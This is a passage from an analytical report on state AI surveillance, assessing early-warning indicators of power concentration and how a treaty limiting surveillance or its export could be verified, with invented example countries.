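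**Removal of oversight** is easier to see because laws are usually public and dated. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement work from its restrictions. But the authorities had already used Sfera against protesters by that year, so the exemption gave little early warning. The indicator also fails where there was never much oversight to remove. Britain, for example, has no specific law on police facial recognition, and auditors found that officers had wide discretion over how to use it.

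**Control by one office** is closest to what an early-warning system is meant to detect. If one ministry can run searches without asking a court, a city or another agency, fewer people can refuse. Sania and colleagues rate Sfera and the Xinjiang platform as the most centralised of the systems they assess, and Flock Safety's network as the most fragmented. Yet informal data-sharing has let US federal agencies get around state laws on number-plate data, and an indicator that recorded only formal control would have missed this. Control is also hard to observe, since public information on oversight and safeguards was thinnest for the Russian, Chinese and Israeli military systems.

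The use of surveillance against opposition figures is the strongest evidence of abuse, but it is usually the last to appear. It can still be an early sign where victims can sue and newspapers report the case, but elsewhere the abuse comes late and stays hidden.

| Indicator | Moves early? | Existing data | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases after unrest | Sometimes, but common everywhere | Beraja and colleagues' deals | None after 2021 |
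| Merged databases | Probably | No worldwide dataset; tenders and leaks | Irregular |
| Removal of oversight | Sometimes | V-Dem's scores for legislatures and courts, not specific to surveillance | Yearly |
| Control by one office | Probably | No worldwide dataset; contracts and access logs | Irregular |
| Use against opposition figures | Usually late | Privacy International's cases | Irregular |
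| | | Digital Society Project's scores for online monitoring and arrests | Yearly |

The yearly data are the least specific to AI surveillance, and no dataset regularly covers the two most promising indicators. The Digital Society Project also shares expert coders with V-Dem's other surveys. A worsening score for online monitoring and a falling democracy score may therefore partly reflect the same people's opinion of the same government, which would make one score seem to predict the other.

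### Feldstein's swing states

Feldstein's 2022 essay combines capability with institutional weakness, a sensible response to the argument that neither is enough alone. To choose his 67 swing states, he started with every country whose V-Dem electoral democracy score fell between Serbia's 0.34 and Jamaica's 0.81. He then dropped small island states, countries with fewer than two million people, and eight that were clearly authoritarian or in recent turmoil, such as Mali and Myanmar. Forty-four of the 67 had AI surveillance.

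As a warning list, 44 countries is too long, and it leaves out places where power had just changed hands by force.

Nord and colleagues' report allows a rough check of Feldstein's 67 swing states against the other 112 countries. In 2025, 24 swing states (36 percent) were in democratic decline, compared with 20 of the others (18 percent). But ten swing states (15 percent) were becoming more democratic, compared with eight of the others (7 percent). Swing states were therefore about twice as likely to be moving in either direction, as their name suggests.

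Even the first comparison shows little forecasting success. Feldstein had already described Hungary, India and the Philippines as backsliding in 2022, and all three are among the 24. The United States, where Nord and colleagues describe the speed of decline as unprecedented in modern history, was not on his list.

This check covers only the institutional half of the idea. To test whether AI surveillance adds to the warning, a researcher could count how many of the 24 declining countries were among the 44 that had it. If surveillance were unrelated to decline, the expected number would be about 16. Twenty or more would be unlikely to arise by chance, though the reason could still be that journalists look harder for cameras in countries where democracy is weakening.

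### Why most warnings would be false

Even a good indicator produces mostly false warnings when the event is rare. Imagine a system that covers 180 countries, in five of which a small group really does begin to concentrate power each year. The system detects 80 percent of these onsets and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other countries:

true warnings = 5 × 0.80 = 4

false warnings = 175 × 0.10 = 17.5

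In a typical year it would issue four true warnings and about 17 false ones, so fewer than one warning in five would be right. It would also miss one onset.

Five onsets a year is a reasonable figure for democratic decline in general. Nord and colleagues cite 105 episodes over the past 25 years, or about four a year. Cases where AI surveillance played an important part must be rarer, which makes the problem worse:

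| Onsets a year | Detected | False alarm rate | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 10% | 4 | 17.5 | 19% |
| 5 | 80% | 2% | 4 | 3.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 0.8 | 17.9 | 4% |

Reducing false alarms from 10 to 2 percent helps far more than detecting all five onsets instead of four, which would raise the share of correct warnings only from 19 to 22 percent. An indicator that half the world's governments show, such as having AI surveillance, is therefore almost useless on its own, even if it detects every onset.

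The example also assumes that errors are spread evenly. With reporting bias, the false warnings would probably occur mainly in democracies and the missed onsets mainly in closed states.

### What existing forecasts achieve

The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, forecasts an even rarer event, the start of a mass killing. The project defines a mass killing as armed groups killing at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because of the victims' membership in a particular group. A new mass killing begins in about 1.4 percent of countries each year, according to the project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024).

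The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* reports, based on a 2020 analysis, that 21 of 33 mass killings that began after 1993 were in countries on the model's top-30 list. Treating every country with an estimated risk of at least 4 percent as high-risk would have identified 71 percent of them, with about twenty false warnings for each correct one. True warnings did not outnumber false ones at any threshold.

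Forecasts of democratic decline have done better than those of mass killing. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* estimates the risk that a country will fall to a less democratic category within two years, for instance from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy. In tests on 2010 to 2019, it scored 0.45 on a measure that averages the share of warnings that were correct as the warning threshold is lowered to catch more cases. Guessing would score about 0.04, and the mass-killing model scored no higher than 0.16 in any period. Both models scored 0.85 on another common measure, the chance that a real case gets a higher risk score than a non-case. This second measure does not show the difference between the models because it does not account for how rare the event is.

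Some of V-Dem's advantage may come from an easier task, since a small change can push a country that is just above the line between two classes below it, and this is easier to predict than a leader's attempt to escape all checks. The latest forecast on the project's page covers 2022 and 2023, so governments cannot use it for current warnings.

Forecasting is even easier when the event is already happening, and wars often continue from one year to the next. VIEWS, a conflict forecasting system, correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025). An early-warning system for power concentration would have to identify countries where nothing as visible as a war had begun.

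Experts are an alternative to models, but they tend to overpredict. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little examined 69 forecasts of bad political events in the United States, each with about 250 expert answers. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45 percent, but 22 percent happened. Pooling the answers helped a great deal, as only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50 percent occurred, compared with 13 of the 16 above 75 percent.

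Because the outcomes were known, Little was able to correct for the experts' pessimism, but nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about AI surveillance. Little and Meng have also argued that some of the recent decline in democracy scores may be due to growing pessimism among the experts who assign them. If so, some of the onsets of democratic decline that researchers use to test a warning system would not be real.

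### Where surveillance data could fit

The 2025–26 edition of the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* includes no risk factors about surveillance technology. The closest are censorship, freedom of discussion and repression of civil society. Surveillance data would not meet the project's requirements, which include regular updates, coverage of nearly every country and records going back to at least 1960. The AIGS Index does not give dates for the systems it lists, and the Digital Society Project's yearly scores start only in 2000.

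Delay is a problem even for data that do qualify. The Early Warning Project used data from 2023 for its forecast for 2024 and 2025, which it published in December 2024, when half the forecast period had already passed. Faster models are possible. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, for example, presents monthly forecasts of regime collapse. But a surveillance index updated every three years would not improve a monthly model.

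Surveillance records could be more useful in a second stage, after researchers have used a general model to choose which countries to examine. In the example with 180 countries, they would study the 21 or 22 that received a warning. If this review confirmed 90 percent of the real cases and cleared 90 percent of the false ones, 3.6 true warnings and fewer than two false ones would remain, so about two in three of the remaining warnings would be right. Researchers could look for merged databases in tenders and for ministry accounts in draft contracts. These records would not need to exist for every country or go back to 1960.

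Those percentages are assumptions, and they depend on researchers finding documents. In a closed state, researchers might find none and clear the government for that reason, so a second stage would need a separate category for countries where they found too little to decide. How much to spend on each search also depends on what a warning leads to. Four false warnings for every true one is tolerable if a warning sends a researcher to read contracts, but not if it leads to sanctions.

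## Could the data verify a treaty on state AI surveillance?

No treaty specifically obliges governments to limit AI surveillance. General human rights treaties protect privacy, and the European Court of Human Rights enforced one against Russia over facial recognition on the Moscow metro. But those treaties do not require governments to declare which systems they have. Members of a treaty on AI surveillance would need better data than anyone collects now to check that the others were complying.

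### The rules in late 2026

The closest thing to such a treaty is a convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe (2024), a 46-country organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024 and covers AI used by public authorities. Its preamble opposes "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", but its binding articles are much more general. They require each government to protect privacy, manage the risks of AI systems and assess whether certain uses should be banned or temporarily halted. A government that makes this assessment in good faith and decides against a ban has met this last requirement.

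Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. An interior ministry that tracks strike organisers could call them a security threat and treat the tracking as exempt, and the convention creates no inspectors who could check that claim.

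Countries that join the convention must report within two years and periodically after that. The reports cover what a government has done to apply the convention, such as passing laws, so a country could file an accurate report without mentioning its surveillance cameras.

Even this duty has been slow to take effect. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, according to eucrim's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* lists one ratification up to the end of June 2026, by the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member.

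The EU's AI Act is stricter, but it is the law of 27 countries rather than a treaty that others can join. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public, with exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply: the system identifies people remotely, it works in real time, the space is open to the public, and the purpose is law enforcement.

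Where national law allows, police may still use the technology to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They may also use it to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* notes that governments can go further than the Act and also ban police from running recognition on recorded footage.

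Police normally need approval from a court or independent authority before each use, and they must notify two national regulators afterwards. The regulators report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes combined figures without sensitive operational details. Because these reports count uses, they are much closer to verification than anything in the convention. But the regulators rely on the police to report each use, so a total of zero could mean either that a force obeyed the ban or that it didn't report its uses. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security.

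### Calls for a ban

Amnesty International (2021) and more than 170 other organisations called for a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The same year, the UN human rights office asked for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places (Biometric Update, *UN rights report calls for moratorium on remote biometrics in public*). According to ARTICLE 19's *UN new resolution on human rights defenders*, a later UN resolution was the first to call on governments to ensure that nobody uses biometric recognition for mass surveillance. Such resolutions are not legally binding. *Global frameworks for regulating facial recognition technology and artificial intelligence* (Öge and Quintin, 2025) concludes that international initiatives still fall short of enforceable standards.

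Several proposals followed in 2026. In April, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly, an independent expert who reports to the UN, recommended strict prohibitions on predictive policing, social scoring and facial recognition "used indiscriminately". She also urged the UN to adopt binding standards, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report*. That spring, UN experts raised the possibility of a binding international framework on digital surveillance in a joint statement, reported in Digital Watch's *UN experts warn of growing risks from digital surveillance and AI misuse*. In Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada's *Chilling effects of digital surveillance*, campaign groups asked the Human Rights Council for a binding instrument.

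*Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a position paper by the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights dated 19 June, is about protecting human rights when governments use the technology for policing, counter-terrorism and national security. It therefore covers the uses that the Council of Europe's convention lets governments exempt. It advises governments but does not require them to report anything. The current rapporteur, Ben Saul, has called for human oversight, expert independent regulators and specific laws on AI in national security, as Oostrom-Kwok reports in *How AI is reshaping counter-terrorism and why human oversight matters*.

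### What verification would require

Verifying a treaty means checking, to an agreed standard of evidence, whether a party keeps a defined obligation. The obligation must be precise enough that two inspectors looking at the same evidence would reach the same answer. A ban on facial recognition "used indiscriminately" might be worth having, but it would be very hard to verify, because two inspectors could read the same watchlist of 400 names and disagree about whether it was indiscriminate.

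Suppose that the country containing Sorvana, the invented port city, joins a treaty in January 2027. Its government would first declare its surveillance systems, for example 700 cameras in Sorvana, 90 of them running live recognition. Other members would check this declaration, which would then become the baseline. Without a baseline, an inspector who found recognition on 120 cameras in 2028 could not tell whether the government had added 30 or had started with 120. No existing dataset could provide this baseline. The AIGS Index records neither dates nor numbers of cameras, and sales records do not show what is switched on.

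Members would also need evidence that does not come from the government they are checking, which is the hardest part. In their joint statement, the UN experts warned that it is increasingly difficult to know when surveillance tools are operating, who controls them and whom they target (JURIST, *UN rights experts concerned over increasing use of intrusive surveillance technologies*, 2026).

Finally, a treaty would need a way to resolve doubts, because honest mistakes are common. Three English councils first said they used facial recognition and later denied it. A treaty body that relied on their first answers might have accused them wrongly. It would do better to ask for an explanation, inspect if the answer was unconvincing, and only then decide.

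A treaty would also need a rule for governments that refuse to explain. In the Moscow case, the court counted Russia's lack of another explanation against it. A treaty could similarly let silence count against a government once others had produced good evidence.

### A ban on live facial recognition in public places

A treaty that simply banned live facial recognition in public places, without the EU's exceptions, would still have to define "live". If a search counts as live when it takes place within ten minutes of filming, police can avoid the ban by waiting eleven minutes. The AI Act also counts searches after "limited short delays" as live, which makes evasion harder but leaves room to argue about what is short. "Public places" is no easier to define, since a shopping mall might run the recognition itself and telephone the police about a match.

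Open use would be easy to detect. Police in Western Australia scan faces from a marked van, according to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA condemns WA Police deployment of live facial recognition* (2026), so anyone walking past could report it. Laws can also reveal planned surveillance. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Peaceful Assembly* describes how Hungary extended facial recognition to all petty offences, which exposed peaceful demonstrators to identification. Such a law would justify asking the government for an explanation but would not by itself prove a breach, because police might only search photographs taken earlier.

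Street photographs and network scans would seldom help detect the secret use of recognition software with ordinary-looking cameras, because the software can be turned on without any visible change to the camera. Inspectors would have to trace the video to the software that analyses it.

Say the government declares that it has stopped, but keeps live recognition running on 90 of Sorvana's 700 cameras. Inspectors pick 20 cameras at random and trace each one's feed. The chance that they pick at least one of the 90 is:

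1 − (610/700 × 609/699 × … × 591/681) ≈ 94%

If police keep recognition running on only five cameras, perhaps those outside the dockers' union, the chance of detection drops to about 14 percent. Inspectors could raise it by choosing places where a government would most want to identify people. But both figures assume that police leave the software running during the visit, and police who wanted to hide it would turn it off.

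Inspectors would learn more from server logs than from cameras. If a log records when a camera captured a face and when the software searched for it, a gap of a few seconds would indicate a live search. Inspectors could check this months later if police had kept the logs and had no second server. A small unit with its own server and a feed from a few cameras would probably go undetected until a member reported it.

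### A ban on exports to listed users

A second treaty might prohibit exports of AI surveillance to named police forces and ministries. Every member would have to refuse the same users, whereas under export licensing each government judges buyers for itself.

Since a sale has two sides, each can declare it and a treaty body can compare the two declarations. Suppose an invented exporter, Aldia, and its customers each report how many systems changed hands in 2027:

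| Buyer's country | Aldia declares | Buyer's country declares | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besk | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Corran | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Dovia | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Esmar | 2 | No report | 0 |
| Fenn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 9 |

The two totals agree, but only nine systems match. The difference for Corran may be innocent if Aldia counted five licences and only three systems arrived before the end of the year. Dovia's four imports are more worrying. Aldia may have concealed the sales, or the systems may have reached Dovia through a dealer in a third country. Esmar did not report, so nothing can be concluded about it.

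Fenn appears to comply with the treaty, but its secret police bought three systems from Aldia. Both governments left the systems out of their reports, so comparing the reports reveals no discrepancy. Matching works best when at least one side has a reason to be honest, but here both the seller and the buyer would be admitting a breach. The formula for estimating a total from two lists doesn't help either, because it assumes that one side's omissions are independent of the other's.

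The declarations would have to name the final user and the product as well as the country. Otherwise, all six matching systems in Besk could have gone to a banned ministry through an approved one. The EU's current licensing statistics could not support this matching because they report items and destinations in separate tables.

Other evidence could expose some of the hidden sales. Commercial trade data revealed MSAB shipments to India that did not appear in Sweden's licensing figures, and the Geedge leak identified customers who had not announced their purchases. Inspectors might also look at the seller's records. A company that issues licence keys, answers support tickets and sends software updates usually has a list of who uses its product. If the company is in a country with working courts, that list should be much easier to obtain than anything in Fenn.

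This approach would fail for suppliers outside the treaty and for software that a ministry downloads for free. It would also miss systems that a security agency builds itself, though those would not breach an export ban.

### Gaps in arms reporting

Governments have made declarations of this kind about weapons for decades. The UN Register of Conventional Arms, set up by the General Assembly in 1991, asks all UN members to report their yearly imports and exports of major weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. Reporting is voluntary. More than 120 governments reported at the peak, around 2000, but in some recent years fewer than half as many did. China stopped reporting for about a decade from the late 1990s in protest after the United States listed American arms sales to Taiwan. A surveillance register that listed Hong Kong separately, as the AIGS Index does, could provoke a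 similar dispute.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires its members to report every year, but in recent years roughly a third or more of those due to report have not done so. Some of those that did report let only other members see the figures. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

Members may report either the exports they authorised or those that took place, and they may withhold commercially sensitive or national security information. Aldia's five licences and Corran's three deliveries would both be valid entries. A surveillance treaty could avoid this problem by requiring both figures.

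The UN Register's "nil" report is worth copying. A government with nothing to declare can file one, which distinguishes a claim of no transfers from a failure to answer. The published AIGS Index makes no such distinction. Even a false nil report is useful, because the government has made a claim that others can disprove.

Weapons are also easier to track than software. Tanks are hard to copy and usually cross borders by ship or train, whereas a buyer can copy surveillance software in minutes. SIPRI can independently count major arms transfers from public sources, which gives outsiders something to compare with governments' declarations. The nearest equivalent for surveillance software is Beraja and colleagues' list of company announcements, which ends in 2021. If a third of governments fail to report tanks under a binding treaty, a surveillance treaty should not rely on most members reporting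 software.

### A published register of systems

A third obligation might allow any system but require governments to publish the purpose, supplier, operator and status of each one. This would be the easiest of the three to verify, because one reliable document about an unlisted system would prove a breach. Investigators would not have to establish whether the system was live, covert or harmful.

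Researchers could estimate how complete a register was by checking it against systems found in other sources. If they collected 40 systems in one country from court files, tenders and leaks, and 34 were in the register, the estimate would be 85 percent, with a plausible range of about 71 to 93 percent because the sample is small. This estimate covers only systems that leave traces in those sources. If an agency's systems never appear there, the register could omit all of them and the estimate would still be 85 percent.

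Each entry in the register should state, in a standard form, which functions are on, how many cameras use them and when someone last checked. An entry that said only "Video management, 130 cameras" could describe Preston, where nearly all of the cameras have no watchlist, or a place where police search every face. General-purpose language models would be the largest gap, since a ministry could honestly list one as office software, and any surveillance would show up only in logs of what staff asked it to do.

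The AI Act also requires police to register some systems in an EU database, in a section closed to the public. Regulators can use that section to check on police, but journalists and defence lawyers, who find many of the undeclared systems, cannot compare it with what they have found.

### Would inspection expose police and intelligence methods?

Governments have a serious argument against outside inspection. A wanted man who learned which 90 cameras had facial recognition could avoid them, and disclosing a watchlist might reveal an informant or an undercover investigation. Foreign inspectors could also pass what they saw to their own intelligence services.

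This is a better argument against publishing operational details than against inspection. Inspectors can check that a court approved every search without publishing the names, much as EU regulators receive notifications but leave sensitive details out of their reports. More than 90 countries have already accepted an optional protocol to the UN Convention against Torture that lets international inspectors enter police stations. The inspectors' reports normally stay confidential unless the government agrees to publication.

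The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors, is a less suitable model. When another member demands an inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers. These measures protect secrets while inspectors look for chemicals, but inspectors for a surveillance treaty would need to examine the computers. No government seems to have requested such an inspection in the nearly three decades since the convention took effect, so a right to demand one may go unused even if a surveillance treaty includes it.

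Cryptography could reduce how much of their search log police have to show inspectors. Each day police could publish a hash of the log, which is a short code computed from the file. The code reveals nothing useful about the searches, but it would no longer match if anyone later changed the log. Inspectors could then ask to see the logs for a few randomly chosen days and check that they had not been edited since. A hash cannot reveal a search that was never logged, so inspectors would still need some way to find a second server where police could run unlogged searches.

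Some governments already let a foreign supplier's technicians into these rooms, as Myanmar did with Geedge's. These governments can still object that inspectors are less friendly than suppliers, but they can't object that the equipment is too secret for any outsider to see.

The objection is strongest for intelligence agencies, whose sources may be in danger if even the existence of a system becomes known. A treaty could exempt these agencies, as the Council of Europe's convention and the AI Act largely do, and more governments would probably sign it. But if Sorvana's interior ministry could then move its watchlist from the police to the intelligence service, inspectors would find that the police complied while the government still used the cameras to look for the strike organisers. A narrower exemption would cover only named agencies and let a domestic judge with access to secrets check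 that the police were not using those agencies to evade the treaty. Other members would have to trust that judge, which is reasonable where courts regularly rule against the government but much less so in the countries where a treaty would matter most.
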